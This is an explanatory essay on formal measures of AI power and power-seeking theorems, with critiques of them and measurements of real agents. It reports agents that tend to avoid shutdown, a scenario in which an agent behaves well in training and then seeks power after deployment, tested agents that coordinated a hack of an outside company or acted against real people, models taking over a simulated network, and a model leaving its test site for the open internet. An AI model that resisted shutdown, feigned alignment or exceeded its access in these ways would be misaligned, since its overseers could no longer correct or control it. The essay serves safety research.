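A person's power in bits doesn't depend on rewards, so multiplying rewards by ten can't inflate it. But a modeller can still inflate it by dividing her goals more finely, much as dividing the prisoner's cell into three states raised his POWER. Suppose a person can reach only the kitchen. If "be in the kitchen" is her only goal, she has 0 bits of power. If the modeller replaces that goal with ten, one for each of ten spots in the kitchen she can reach with certainty, she has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

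Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that scores can be distorted or manipulated when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest deriving the goals from the model itself instead, for example by making every state a possible goal. This stops anyone from writing a separate list of goals for each person, but a modeller could still describe one person's surroundings in more detail than another's.

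Counting all goals equally is also a moral choice. It means that a person who can choose between two wallpapers has one bit of power, and so does a patient who can accept or refuse an operation. The earlier paper allows goals to be weighted by plausibility, and the later one suggests that an AI could gradually learn which goals people have. Either change would make the metric more sensible but would bring back the question of how much one person's goals count relative to another's.

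### Power for those who have little

To combine people's power into one figure, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses the formula

total = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × power)

where ξ (xi) determines how strongly the total favours those with little power. At ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, one with 1 bit adds 0.5, and one with 20 bits adds about a millionth. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum means a higher total, so the AI gains most by helping the people at the bottom.

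Suppose two people have one bit each, so the sum is 1. If the AI takes away one person's only choice and gives the other 20 bits, the sum rises to slightly more than 1, so the total goes down. No gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss. The earlier paper chooses ξ = 1 for this reason and describes it as protecting a person's last binary choice.

This protection can fail when several other people gain. If three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's choice away and giving the other two 20 bits each reduces the sum to just over 1, so the total goes up. The later paper proves that the protection holds against gains to k other people who also start with one bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person at ξ = 1 and three at ξ = 2. Protecting someone's last choice against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

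The formula also doesn't always lead to equal shares. In an example from the earlier paper, an AI divides one unit of a resource between two people. If a share m gives a person m bits, the AI divides the resource equally. If it gives her m² bits, so that large shares are disproportionately useful, the AI gives everything to one person at ξ = 1. Heitzig and Potham concede that their demands for equality may look extreme, but defend them with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

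### What this means for people and an AI

The total includes only human power, so an AI that maximises it has no direct reason to keep its own power below ours. Heitzig and Potham show this with an AI that opens a series of boxes full of switches, where each switch controls a different aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the AI can read the rest. The AI gives people the switches they can use, keeps the others, and moves on to the next box.

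If each box has ten switches and the person can read the labels on four, then after five boxes the person controls 20 aspects of the world and the AI controls 30. Both have gained power and the gap has widened, as in the example with 0.70 and 0.95. The AI doesn't use its switches in this version, because that would only delay opening the next box. It would use them if it had to flip them all first. The later paper calls it debatable whether an AI's growing power is a problem as long as human power grows with it. The answer depends on whether the AI's switches could also be used against people, which we can't determine from their number.

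The published test of the metrics, in the earlier paper, is much simpler. One robot and one person share a small grid, where a locked door separates the person from the cell she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which cell this is and treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way. This shows that an AI can learn to be useful without guessing what a person wants. But the test included only one person, so it couldn't show how the robot would divide power between people. It also gave the robot no opportunity to gain power over her.

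The later paper analyses small models mathematically and leaves further tests to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to influence other people's power, which matters for judging who could harm whom. They also call for tests with real people in large environments and for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. They worry, among other things, that an AI could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and believe that it is empowering people when it isn't.

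These bits are also hard to use as a measure of safety. The metrics take the AI's actual policy as given, so someone who depends entirely on a helpful AI can have a very high score. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance at every step that it will break down or start working against people. The score would then fall most for people who have no other way to reach their goals.

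## Whether a powerful position predicts power-seeking

POWER describes a position, and showing that agents will move to positions with more of it requires a separate argument. For example, a robot that wants to be off will switch itself off, even if it would have more POWER by staying on. The worry about power-seeking AI concerns what agents do, so it depends on the claim that they will move to positions with more POWER.

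Turner and colleagues connect the two claims through the agent's actions. One action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. At γ = 0.9 and with independent uniform rewards, the robot in the dock can drive to the hall, which has a POWER of 0.667, or switch itself off, which leads to a state with a POWER of 0.5. Driving therefore seeks more POWER, even though it lowers the robot's POWER from 0.734 in the dock, because the definition compares the actions with each other and not with the robot's present state.

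In the technical sense used here, an agent can perform a POWER-seeking action without wanting power. A robot that rolls into the hall because its brakes have failed performs one, and so does a robot that enters the hall on its way to the kitchen.

Turner and colleagues describe which action agents tend to take using *optimality probability*, the probability over the goal distribution that an action is optimal. In the dock, driving is optimal if 0.1 times the hall's reward plus 0.9 times the better room's reward exceeds the reward for Off. The reward for Off is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so the probability that driving is optimal equals the average of the weighted sum, 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65. Here the action that seeks more POWER is also optimal for most goals, and the theorems give conditions under which this holds.

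### Two doors that lock

Suppose the robot is in a corridor with two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to the room with a balcony, and the right door leads to the pair of rooms. As in proposition 6.6, relabelling turns every future behind the left door into one behind the right door, and the right door also leads to an extra future.

Two conclusions follow from this for every discount rate γ (Proposition 6.9). The first is that going right leads to at least as much POWER as going left for most distributions in any orbit (the set of relabelled versions of a goal distribution). The second is that going right is at least as likely to be optimal, again for most distributions in any orbit. Because of the extra future, the reverse claims are false when γ is strictly between 0 and 1. The first conclusion requires that the robot can't get back to the corridor after going left. The second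 requires that the rooms behind the two doors have no other way in from the corridor.

The tendency can be modest. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going right leads to more POWER but is optimal for only 29/48 of goals, or about 60%.

Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot that has to cross a room with a vase. Breaking the vase at once would rule out every future in which it stays whole, so optimal policies tend not to do it. But the proposition is as hard to apply as proposition 6.6. It doesn't cover the choice in the robot's dock, because Off is one step away and the kitchen is two.

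### Where a patient agent ends up

Like proposition 6.12, theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by ignoring the journey. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so only the long-run share of time they spend in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call a set of such shares a *recurrent state distribution*. Staying in the kitchen forever is one, and spending half the time in a room and half on its balcony is another.

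The theorem compares two groups of these long-run outcomes. Suppose the first group contains a relabelled copy of the second, and neither group shares any states with the agent's other non-dominated outcomes. Then, for most distributions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the first group as in the second. The dock now meets these conditions, with the kitchen and the workshop in the first group and Off in the second.

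Corollary 6.14 compares staying forever in one particular state with all the agent's other long-run outcomes. If the agent could also stay forever in some other state, it tends to end up somewhere other than the first. If there are a hundred permanent outcomes and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is best for only 1% of goals.

The agent may still pass through states it tends not to stay in. For example, a robot that tends not to idle forever in the centre of a room may still pass through the centre. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere must have avoided shutdown entirely. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude from a result about long-run outcomes that such agents tend to avoid being switched off.

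They illustrate the claim with a situation from the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A ghost will kill the player if he goes left, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes. Going left is therefore a bad choice for most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's scoring.

The result depends on how the model describes death. Turner and colleagues have the "game over" state show the final arrangement of the screen, so dying later in another part of the maze counts as a different outcome. If the model instead had a single "game over" state and the player couldn't survive forever, he would end up in the same state whatever he did, and the corollary would give him no reason to dodge the ghost.

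Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount rate γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but none of their theorems proves this. By continuity, strict comparisons of POWER at γ = 1 also hold at slightly lower discount rates. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

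### When the powerful position is a detour

Optimal agents need not tend to seek POWER, even though it is an average of optimal values. An appendix to the paper shows this with a small model. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only 1/3 of goals and the second for 2/3.

Suppose a robot can stay in any of three rooms in a row, but the doors open only forwards, from the first room to the second and from the second to the third. From the entrance, it can go into either the first room or the second. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of the three rooms available from the first averages 3/4, while the best of the two available from the second averages 2/3. Entering the first room therefore seeks more POWER. But a patient robot should enter it only if it is the best of the three,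 which is true for one goal in three, because for the other goals it only delays the robot in reaching the best room.

The two measures disagree because POWER depends on the size of gains and losses, while optimality probability depends only on how often each action is optimal. When the first room is the best, a robot that enters it gains an average of 1/4 per step over one that has skipped it. When it isn't, entering it delays the robot briefly, and the effect on its average reward shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Entering the first room therefore has a mean advantage of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. But even a tiny loss from the delay makes the second room the better choice, and this happens for twice as many goals. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median.

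The example doesn't contradict theorem 6.13, because both actions lead to some of the same rooms. If two actions lead to entirely separate sets of outcomes, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, then the action leading to the larger set scores higher on both measures for most distributions. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

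Even at such a fork, the measures can disagree for a particular goal distribution. Suppose the left door leads to a state worth 0.6 under every goal, while the right door leads to one worth 1 under 40% of goals and 0.5 under the rest. POWER is higher behind the right door (0.7 against 0.6), but most agents should go left, because left is better under 60% of goals. A forecaster therefore can't determine from the POWER scores alone which door an agent will probably choose.

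### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers procedures that take a setting, such as a reward function, and produce outcomes with certain probabilities. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some relabelling turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

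If so, at least as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. If there are n such relabellings and they always produce different settings, at least n times as many favour the second set. This answers the question, raised in the earlier paper, of whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency.

Suppose Pac-Man's game can end in three ways: the ghost kills him, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. The table lists every way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

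| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that maximises utility survives under four of the six settings. An agent that picks an outcome at random survives with probability 2/3 under every setting, so it is retargetable too. An agent that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable.

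The theorem applies even to the random agent, so it requires little of an agent, and "seek power" in the paper's title has a weak meaning. An agent that chooses at random among three outcomes usually survives because two of them involve survival, but it wouldn't resist if someone took the fruit away.

The paper's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. The question is whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. Many more final screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so for most reward functions, an agent that reaches the final screen with the highest reward will have left the room.

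For an agent that has to learn the game, the answer depends on how well it explores. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, isn't good enough at exploring to train an agent that leaves the room, so no change of reward can lead the agent out. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If its agent stays in the first room, where there is a key, the reward for a key must be higher than the reward for a sword, and swapping the two rewards sends the agent out. (An agent that maximised its reward would leave anyway if both items had positive rewards, since it could finish with both.)

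Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. People want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks, and such a method can produce very different behaviour when the reward changes. On this view, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stop people from switching them off.

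The theorem applies only if the reward affects which final outcomes an agent brings about. Turner and Tadepalli consider the result less worrying if the reward affects only the agent's next move. Like the earlier orbit vote, the theorem has the weakness of counting all settings equally, however unlikely a company would be to use them.

### What training leaves open

By 2022, Turner also doubted that the reward function describes a trained agent's goals. In a footnote to their paper, he and Tadepalli acknowledge using the term "reward function" somewhat loosely, and cite his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Rewards change an agent's network during training and so affect how it behaves in new situations, but they don't ensure that it will try to maximise reward there.

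This reservation weakens the link between the 2021 theorems and real systems, because those theorems are about agents that maximise the reward function. It has less effect on the retargetability argument, which treats the reward function as an input to training and depends on whether changing this input changes the outcomes the agent brings about. But somebody still has to show that large networks respond to changes in reward with the necessary symmetry. Turner and Tadepalli prove the symmetry for simple decision rules, but give only a semi-formal argument for learning agents.

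Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals are compatible with an agent's training. Suppose a robot learned its job in a building without a garden or an off switch, and then moves to a building with both. Its training rewards don't determine how much it values either. So for every goal that leads the robot to press the switch, swapping the values of the switch and the garden gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

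In their model, the agent can visit the shutdown state only once, so it gets that reward once, but it can stay in the garden and collect the reward there repeatedly. Suppose the switch is one step away and the garden two, and the robot values one of them at 1 and everything else at 0. At γ = 0.9, the switch is worth 0.9 to a robot that values the switch, and the garden is worth 8.1 to a robot that values the garden. With these distances, if γ is above 1/2, swapping the values assigned to the switch and the garden turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours the garden. Krakovna and Kramar's result also requires a high enough discount rate.

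To turn this into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals compatible with it. This is a strong assumption. A language model's training text, for instance, mentions off switches and gardens many times, so the model is unlikely to end up assigning them random values. The argument also works only if the robot never encountered off switches in training. If it had, swapping the values would have changed its training rewards, and the new goal might no longer be compatible with training.

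Even so, this improves on counting every relabelling, because it excludes goals that conflict with the agent's training. The question is then how training extends to cases it didn't cover, which researchers can study by experiment.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

The most obvious gap in all these arguments is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims:

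- Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that concern about human extinction or permanent disempowerment requires the third claim, and that the theorems don't establish it. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

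A defender can reply that the theorems already cover agents with scruples. A reward function can assign a very low reward to every state in which the agent has robbed a bank, and its best policy is then not to rob one. But this reply also helps Thorstad, because it shifts the disagreement to how likely such goals are, which the theorems don't address.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that the result about shutdown doesn't show that agents would have catastrophic aims. As he reads it, the result shows only that we couldn't simply turn off agents that already had such aims.

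Corollary 6.14 also covers harmless goals, so this reading is too narrow. Suppose a cleaning robot is slightly wrong about what counts as rubbish. If it also prevents people from switching it off, they can't correct the mistake, even though the robot doesn't intend to harm anyone.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how avoiding shutdown leads to disempowering people. The cleaning robot might avoid shutdown just by staying out of reach. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer agents for it to interact with. Thorstad adds that high POWER means only that an agent is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

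### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and each state involves some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By proposition 6.9, the agent then does better by entering Dreamland under most goals. Suppose a patient agent can choose between the kitchen, the workshop and a Dreamland of 98 states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The agent should then enter Dreamland under 98% of goals.

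Thorstad concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that developers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they answer that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive, because the original argument relied on counting shutdown as one state and life outside as many.

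The first half of the dilemma has a good answer. Most possible goals would lead an agent into Dreamland, but people build agents to do useful work, which happens outside it. People wouldn't buy an agent that prefers to count sheep, even though it is safe, and an agent that wants to cure a disease gains nothing by going in.

The second half is harder to answer. A defender can plausibly reply that agents have reason to care about differences between outcomes in the outside world, such as whether a patient recovers, and little reason to care which sheep they are counting. This reply restores the original conclusion about shutdown, but it relies on a view about which differences agents care about, and that view doesn't follow from the symmetries in the model. The POWER score had the same problem when the prisoner's cell was split into three states.

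### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's other main objection in the 2026 paper is that we can't predict what an agent will do from relabelled versions of its goals. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2 each, two on the right at 1 each, and the remaining three at 0, so it prefers shutdown. If we shuffle these eight values at random, a patient agent prefers shutdown only about 19% of the time. But the agent in the example acts on its original values, not the shuffled ones.

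The shuffled values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad doubts that it could. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have reversed this preference. He could also blackmail or murder her, but having more ways to harm her doesn't make him more likely to want to. He expects a superintelligent agent with reasonable training to learn at least this much about morality.

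Thorstad gives a similar reply to older examples of AI systems that pursued the wrong goal. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He says such agents were very simple. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

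The model's answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do. It shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes one, but an agent must also be motivated to reject such plans when it comes across them on its own. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an agent will lack the motivation.

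*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one way this could happen. An agent has acquired broad goals of its own and knows that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well and receives high rewards. These rewards reinforce the goals that led the agent to seek them. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

This account doesn't count relabelled goals. It describes a process by which good training results could strengthen the wrong goals, so it would provide the link between training and motivation that Thorstad demands. But it starts with an agent that already has the wrong goals, so it can't show how likely they are to arise. The paper presents the danger after deployment as speculation.

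The theorems count relabellings, which treats an agent's goals as if nobody had influenced them, whereas Thorstad's comparison with a well-brought-up person assumes that training works about as well as a decent upbringing. Krakovna and Kramar's approach lies in between, since training fixes some of the agent's values and leaves others open.

### What can be predicted without knowing the goals

Christian Tarsney agrees with Thorstad that the existing theorems rely on special assumptions, but thinks there is some truth in the idea behind them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he drops discounted rewards and lets an agent have any utility function over final outcomes. He models the agent's situation as a decision tree, with some branches set by its choices and others by chance. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and a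 more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and make it almost certain that the agent cares about some outcomes more than others, but it is otherwise unrestricted. He then compares two positions, A and B.

| How A compares with B | What the random agent does |
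|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | It is more likely to choose A |
| A also extends B's lotteries in every direction | It almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A also extends the relabelled copy in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

The first row gives some support to the claim that agents want to survive. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, so it has at least as many options, and normally more.

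The third row is weaker than the first because extra lotteries don't always help. Suppose one button leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second button lets the agent choose between a copy of that lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, which has probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and an extra lottery with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent always does better with the first button if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and with the second if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make agents more likely to choose the second button.

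Many real choices don't fit any row of the table, because each option gives the agent something the other lacks. The earlier choice between a veto over one outcome and the ability to make one outcome more likely is an example. Tarsney uses it to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we sometimes can't even tell which choice is more likely.

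One reply is that forecasters usually know something about an agent's goals. Here it would be enough to know whether most outcomes would satisfy the agent or only a few. Tarsney notes that if utilities were independent and uniform, one could calculate the probability of every choice. But such a distribution is hard to justify for real AI systems, and Thorstad also demands that justification.

Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position, whatever its goals. *Near*-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to the utility the agent can expect.

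Whether the agent tries to get such power depends on what it already has and what it could lose. Suppose a successful attempt leads to its best outcome, with a utility of 1, and a failed attempt leads to its worst, with a utility of 0. If its present situation has a utility of 0.2, it should make the attempt whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If its present situation has a utility of 0.9, the chance has to be above 90%.

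Thorstad could object that an agent may dislike the act of seizing power, as most people do. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, a dislike of power-seeking is no more likely than a liking for it, so the overall tendency to seek power might remain. But developers aren't this ignorant of their systems' goals, because they can try to train such a dislike into them. Tarsney leaves open how well this would work, but says that even "a 50/50 chance" that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be cause for worry.

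An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without having to take it from the rest. If they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring, one of them could be sure of getting his choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney doesn't work out when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, a question Turner and colleagues had also left open.

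Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do in a world with many powerful parties, where no single agent could hope for anything like absolute power and trying to gain it would be risky. It would be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent capable enough to have a good chance of gaining such power.

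## What the measure misses in judging risk from real AI systems

An evaluator might try to compute an AI system's POWER to judge whether it has a good chance of gaining power. Suppose the system is an office assistant built as a *language-model agent*. At each step, a program gives the language model text about its situation, such as a web page or a command's output, and carries out the action the model writes in reply. Computing the agent's POWER requires a list of states, the transition probabilities, a goal distribution, and a way to find the best policy for many goals.

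### Which of the inputs exist

Nobody has a usable list of states. An evaluator can save a copy of a test computer's state at any moment, but even 100 on-off settings have about 10³⁰ combinations. A machine that updated a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years for a single sweep of value iteration over them. If the assistant can send email, the state also includes what the recipients know and intend.

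Evaluators of real AI systems also have no table of transition probabilities, but they can estimate some of these in a test environment. They can restore a saved copy of the environment, repeat an action a hundred times and count how often each outcome occurs. This works for a test website but not for a customer who receives an email, because evaluators can't return the customer to their earlier state.

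Evaluators take goals from lists of tasks, such as finding a price or changing a flight. The people who wrote these lists chose tasks they thought worth testing, and those tasks are a poor guide to the goals a badly trained agent might have.

No known method finds the best policy for a system of this size. Evaluators can instead give the agent 200 tasks and record how many it completes. If it completes 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. This completion rate is a rough estimate of policy-relative POWER, which counts only the policies the agent can find. The version of POWER that evaluators can compute today is therefore close to an ordinary benchmark average.

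### A penalty for changing what the agent can do

Turner's attainable utility preservation, the method that led him to study POWER, used scores for many goals to influence an agent's behaviour. In outline, the agent maximises

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × the average of |Q(action) − Q(waiting)|

where Q(action) is the value the agent could still achieve for an auxiliary goal after taking the action, and Q(waiting) is the value if it did nothing for one step. The average is over the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

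Suppose a factory robot can drive straight through a delicate machine for a task reward of 1, or go around it for 0.9. The robot could achieve a value of 6 for each of two auxiliary goals by waiting. Wrecking the machine lowers one of these values to 2, so the average change is 2. The detour changes each value by 0.2. After subtracting λ times the average change, with λ = 0.5, the direct route is worth 0 and the detour 0.8, so the robot goes around.

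The formula penalises increases in what an agent can do as well as decreases. A robot that picks up a master key is penalised for what it can now do, even if it has damaged nothing.

Turner motivates the method by describing how designers work. They give an agent a reward function, watch what it does, and correct the function when they see a mistake. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment. Turner hopes that if an agent stays able to pursue random goals, it will also stay able to pursue the right one once designers specify it.

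After the first tests in small gridworlds, Turner moved to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated levels based on Conway's *Game of Life*. Cells in that game live or die depending on their neighbours, so one careless move can have effects far away. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Turner reports that this added little overhead and did not worsen performance on the intended task.

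Turner then recast the problem as a game between a person and an AI, in which the AI doesn't know its objective until the person reveals it later. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives, a quantity closely related to POWER. But Turner writes that his dissertation presents no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

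One problem is that the penalty concerns the agent's own abilities. If an office assistant changes the password on its user's account and remembers the new one, its abilities stay the same while the user loses access to everything in the account. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes this criticism in general terms. It instead scores how well a person can attain a goal, using what it describes as a hybrid of attainable utility and a measure of which states remain reachable.

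### Empowerment scores for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) avoid choosing a goal distribution by estimating empowerment, the information-theoretic alternative to POWER. Their *effective empowerment* measures how much information an agent's next action gives about a later state, given the present one. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, so n need not be fixed. A discount rate determines how far ahead that state tends to be.

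The measure is also calculated from the actions the agent actually takes, whereas standard empowerment assumes the most informative choice of actions. Suppose a corridor forks and leads to two rooms. An agent that goes left half the time and right half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment at the fork, while an agent that always goes left has 0 bits, even though it could go right just as easily. Song and colleagues give their agents many different tasks so that their actions vary, but the score still misses any ability an agent never uses.

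The method, called EELMA, works from records of what the agent saw and did. It first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with the same meaning, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", get similar lists. It then trains a network to tell the text that later followed a given observation apart from texts taken from other runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. If the action makes the right text much easier to pick out, it had a large influence on what came later.

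Song and colleagues checked EELMA on small games where they could also estimate empowerment by direct counting. In one, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes. In another, it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, with four disks and 81 configurations. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order throughout. Direct counting did much worse than EELMA when the researchers varied the wording of the descriptions. Its typical error was 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA.

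The next test used four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on test websites. On three of the four types of site, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping sites showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. The correlation was only 0.39 when all the WebArena results were pooled.

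A customer-service benchmark gave mixed results too. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with size across three versions of the same model, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did reward. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, empowerment fell as size increased. The smaller models made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence.

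The experiment most relevant to safety used a shop's administration site where the agent had to find the login details before it could do its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True values can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation. The method detected a moment when the agent gained access, even though nobody had listed logging in as something to watch for. It didn't detect misbehaviour, because the task required the login.

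### Routes that are missing from the model

One of the four models in the WebArena study, Qwen2.5-32B, scored surprisingly high on the Reddit tasks even though it was bad at them. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as artificially inflating the score, which is reasonable for measuring skill at the task. For assessing risk, however, it may be the study's most useful finding, because it shows that the agent could reach the open internet. An evaluator who had computed POWER from a list of the test site's pages would not have found this out.

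The same gap can have far more serious consequences. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments coordinated a hack of an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

A POWER estimate can be precise but badly wrong if the evaluator's model leaves out a route the agent could take. Suppose an evaluator models a robot's cell as a single state with no exit, but the cell has a hatch that leads to nine rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them. Under independent uniform rewards, the evaluator estimates the robot's POWER as 1/2. A patient robot's actual POWER is 10/11, because it can choose among ten places, the cell and the nine rooms. Sampling 10,000 goals instead of 100 makes the estimate of 1/2 more precise but doesn't correct it, because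 the model still omits the hatch.

If the rest of the model is right and nobody else reacts, leaving out one of the agent's options can only make the score too low, because an extra option can't reduce the best the agent could do. A high score from an incomplete model is therefore still a reason for concern, but we shouldn't be much reassured by a low one.

Even people who build a small network may not know all the routes through it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part used for research, and two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a setup error had given the models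 more access at the start than intended. They still had no login credentials, and the network had no known attack path, so an evaluator who calculated POWER from the known routes would have given the goal of taking over the research network a value of zero.

Some incidents involve a route that the testers already knew about. In July 2026, AISI also found that models in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI stresses that the models had not escaped, because it had deliberately given them internet access. A complete map of the routes open to the models would have included that access, but it would not have shown which models would misuse it.

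### Different models with the same score

POWER assumes perfect planning, so its value doesn't depend on which model is acting. The results on Zero Energy show how much this leaves out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
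| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three models have the same POWER in this network, because the successful policies existed even while GPT-5.6 Sol was failing. Policy-relative POWER would separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models. But at a discount rate close to 1, it would barely distinguish the two newer models from each other, though the difference between 43 hours and 15 could matter a great deal to people trying to stop an attack.

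These results measure ability under favourable conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Whether a model would attack something nobody had asked it to attack is a separate question. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, published by AISI in September 2026, examines one form of this. A *supply-chain attack* targets software in order to reach the people who rely on it. The models had a difficult cybersecurity challenge to solve, and the attacks were on simulated open-source projects outside its scope.

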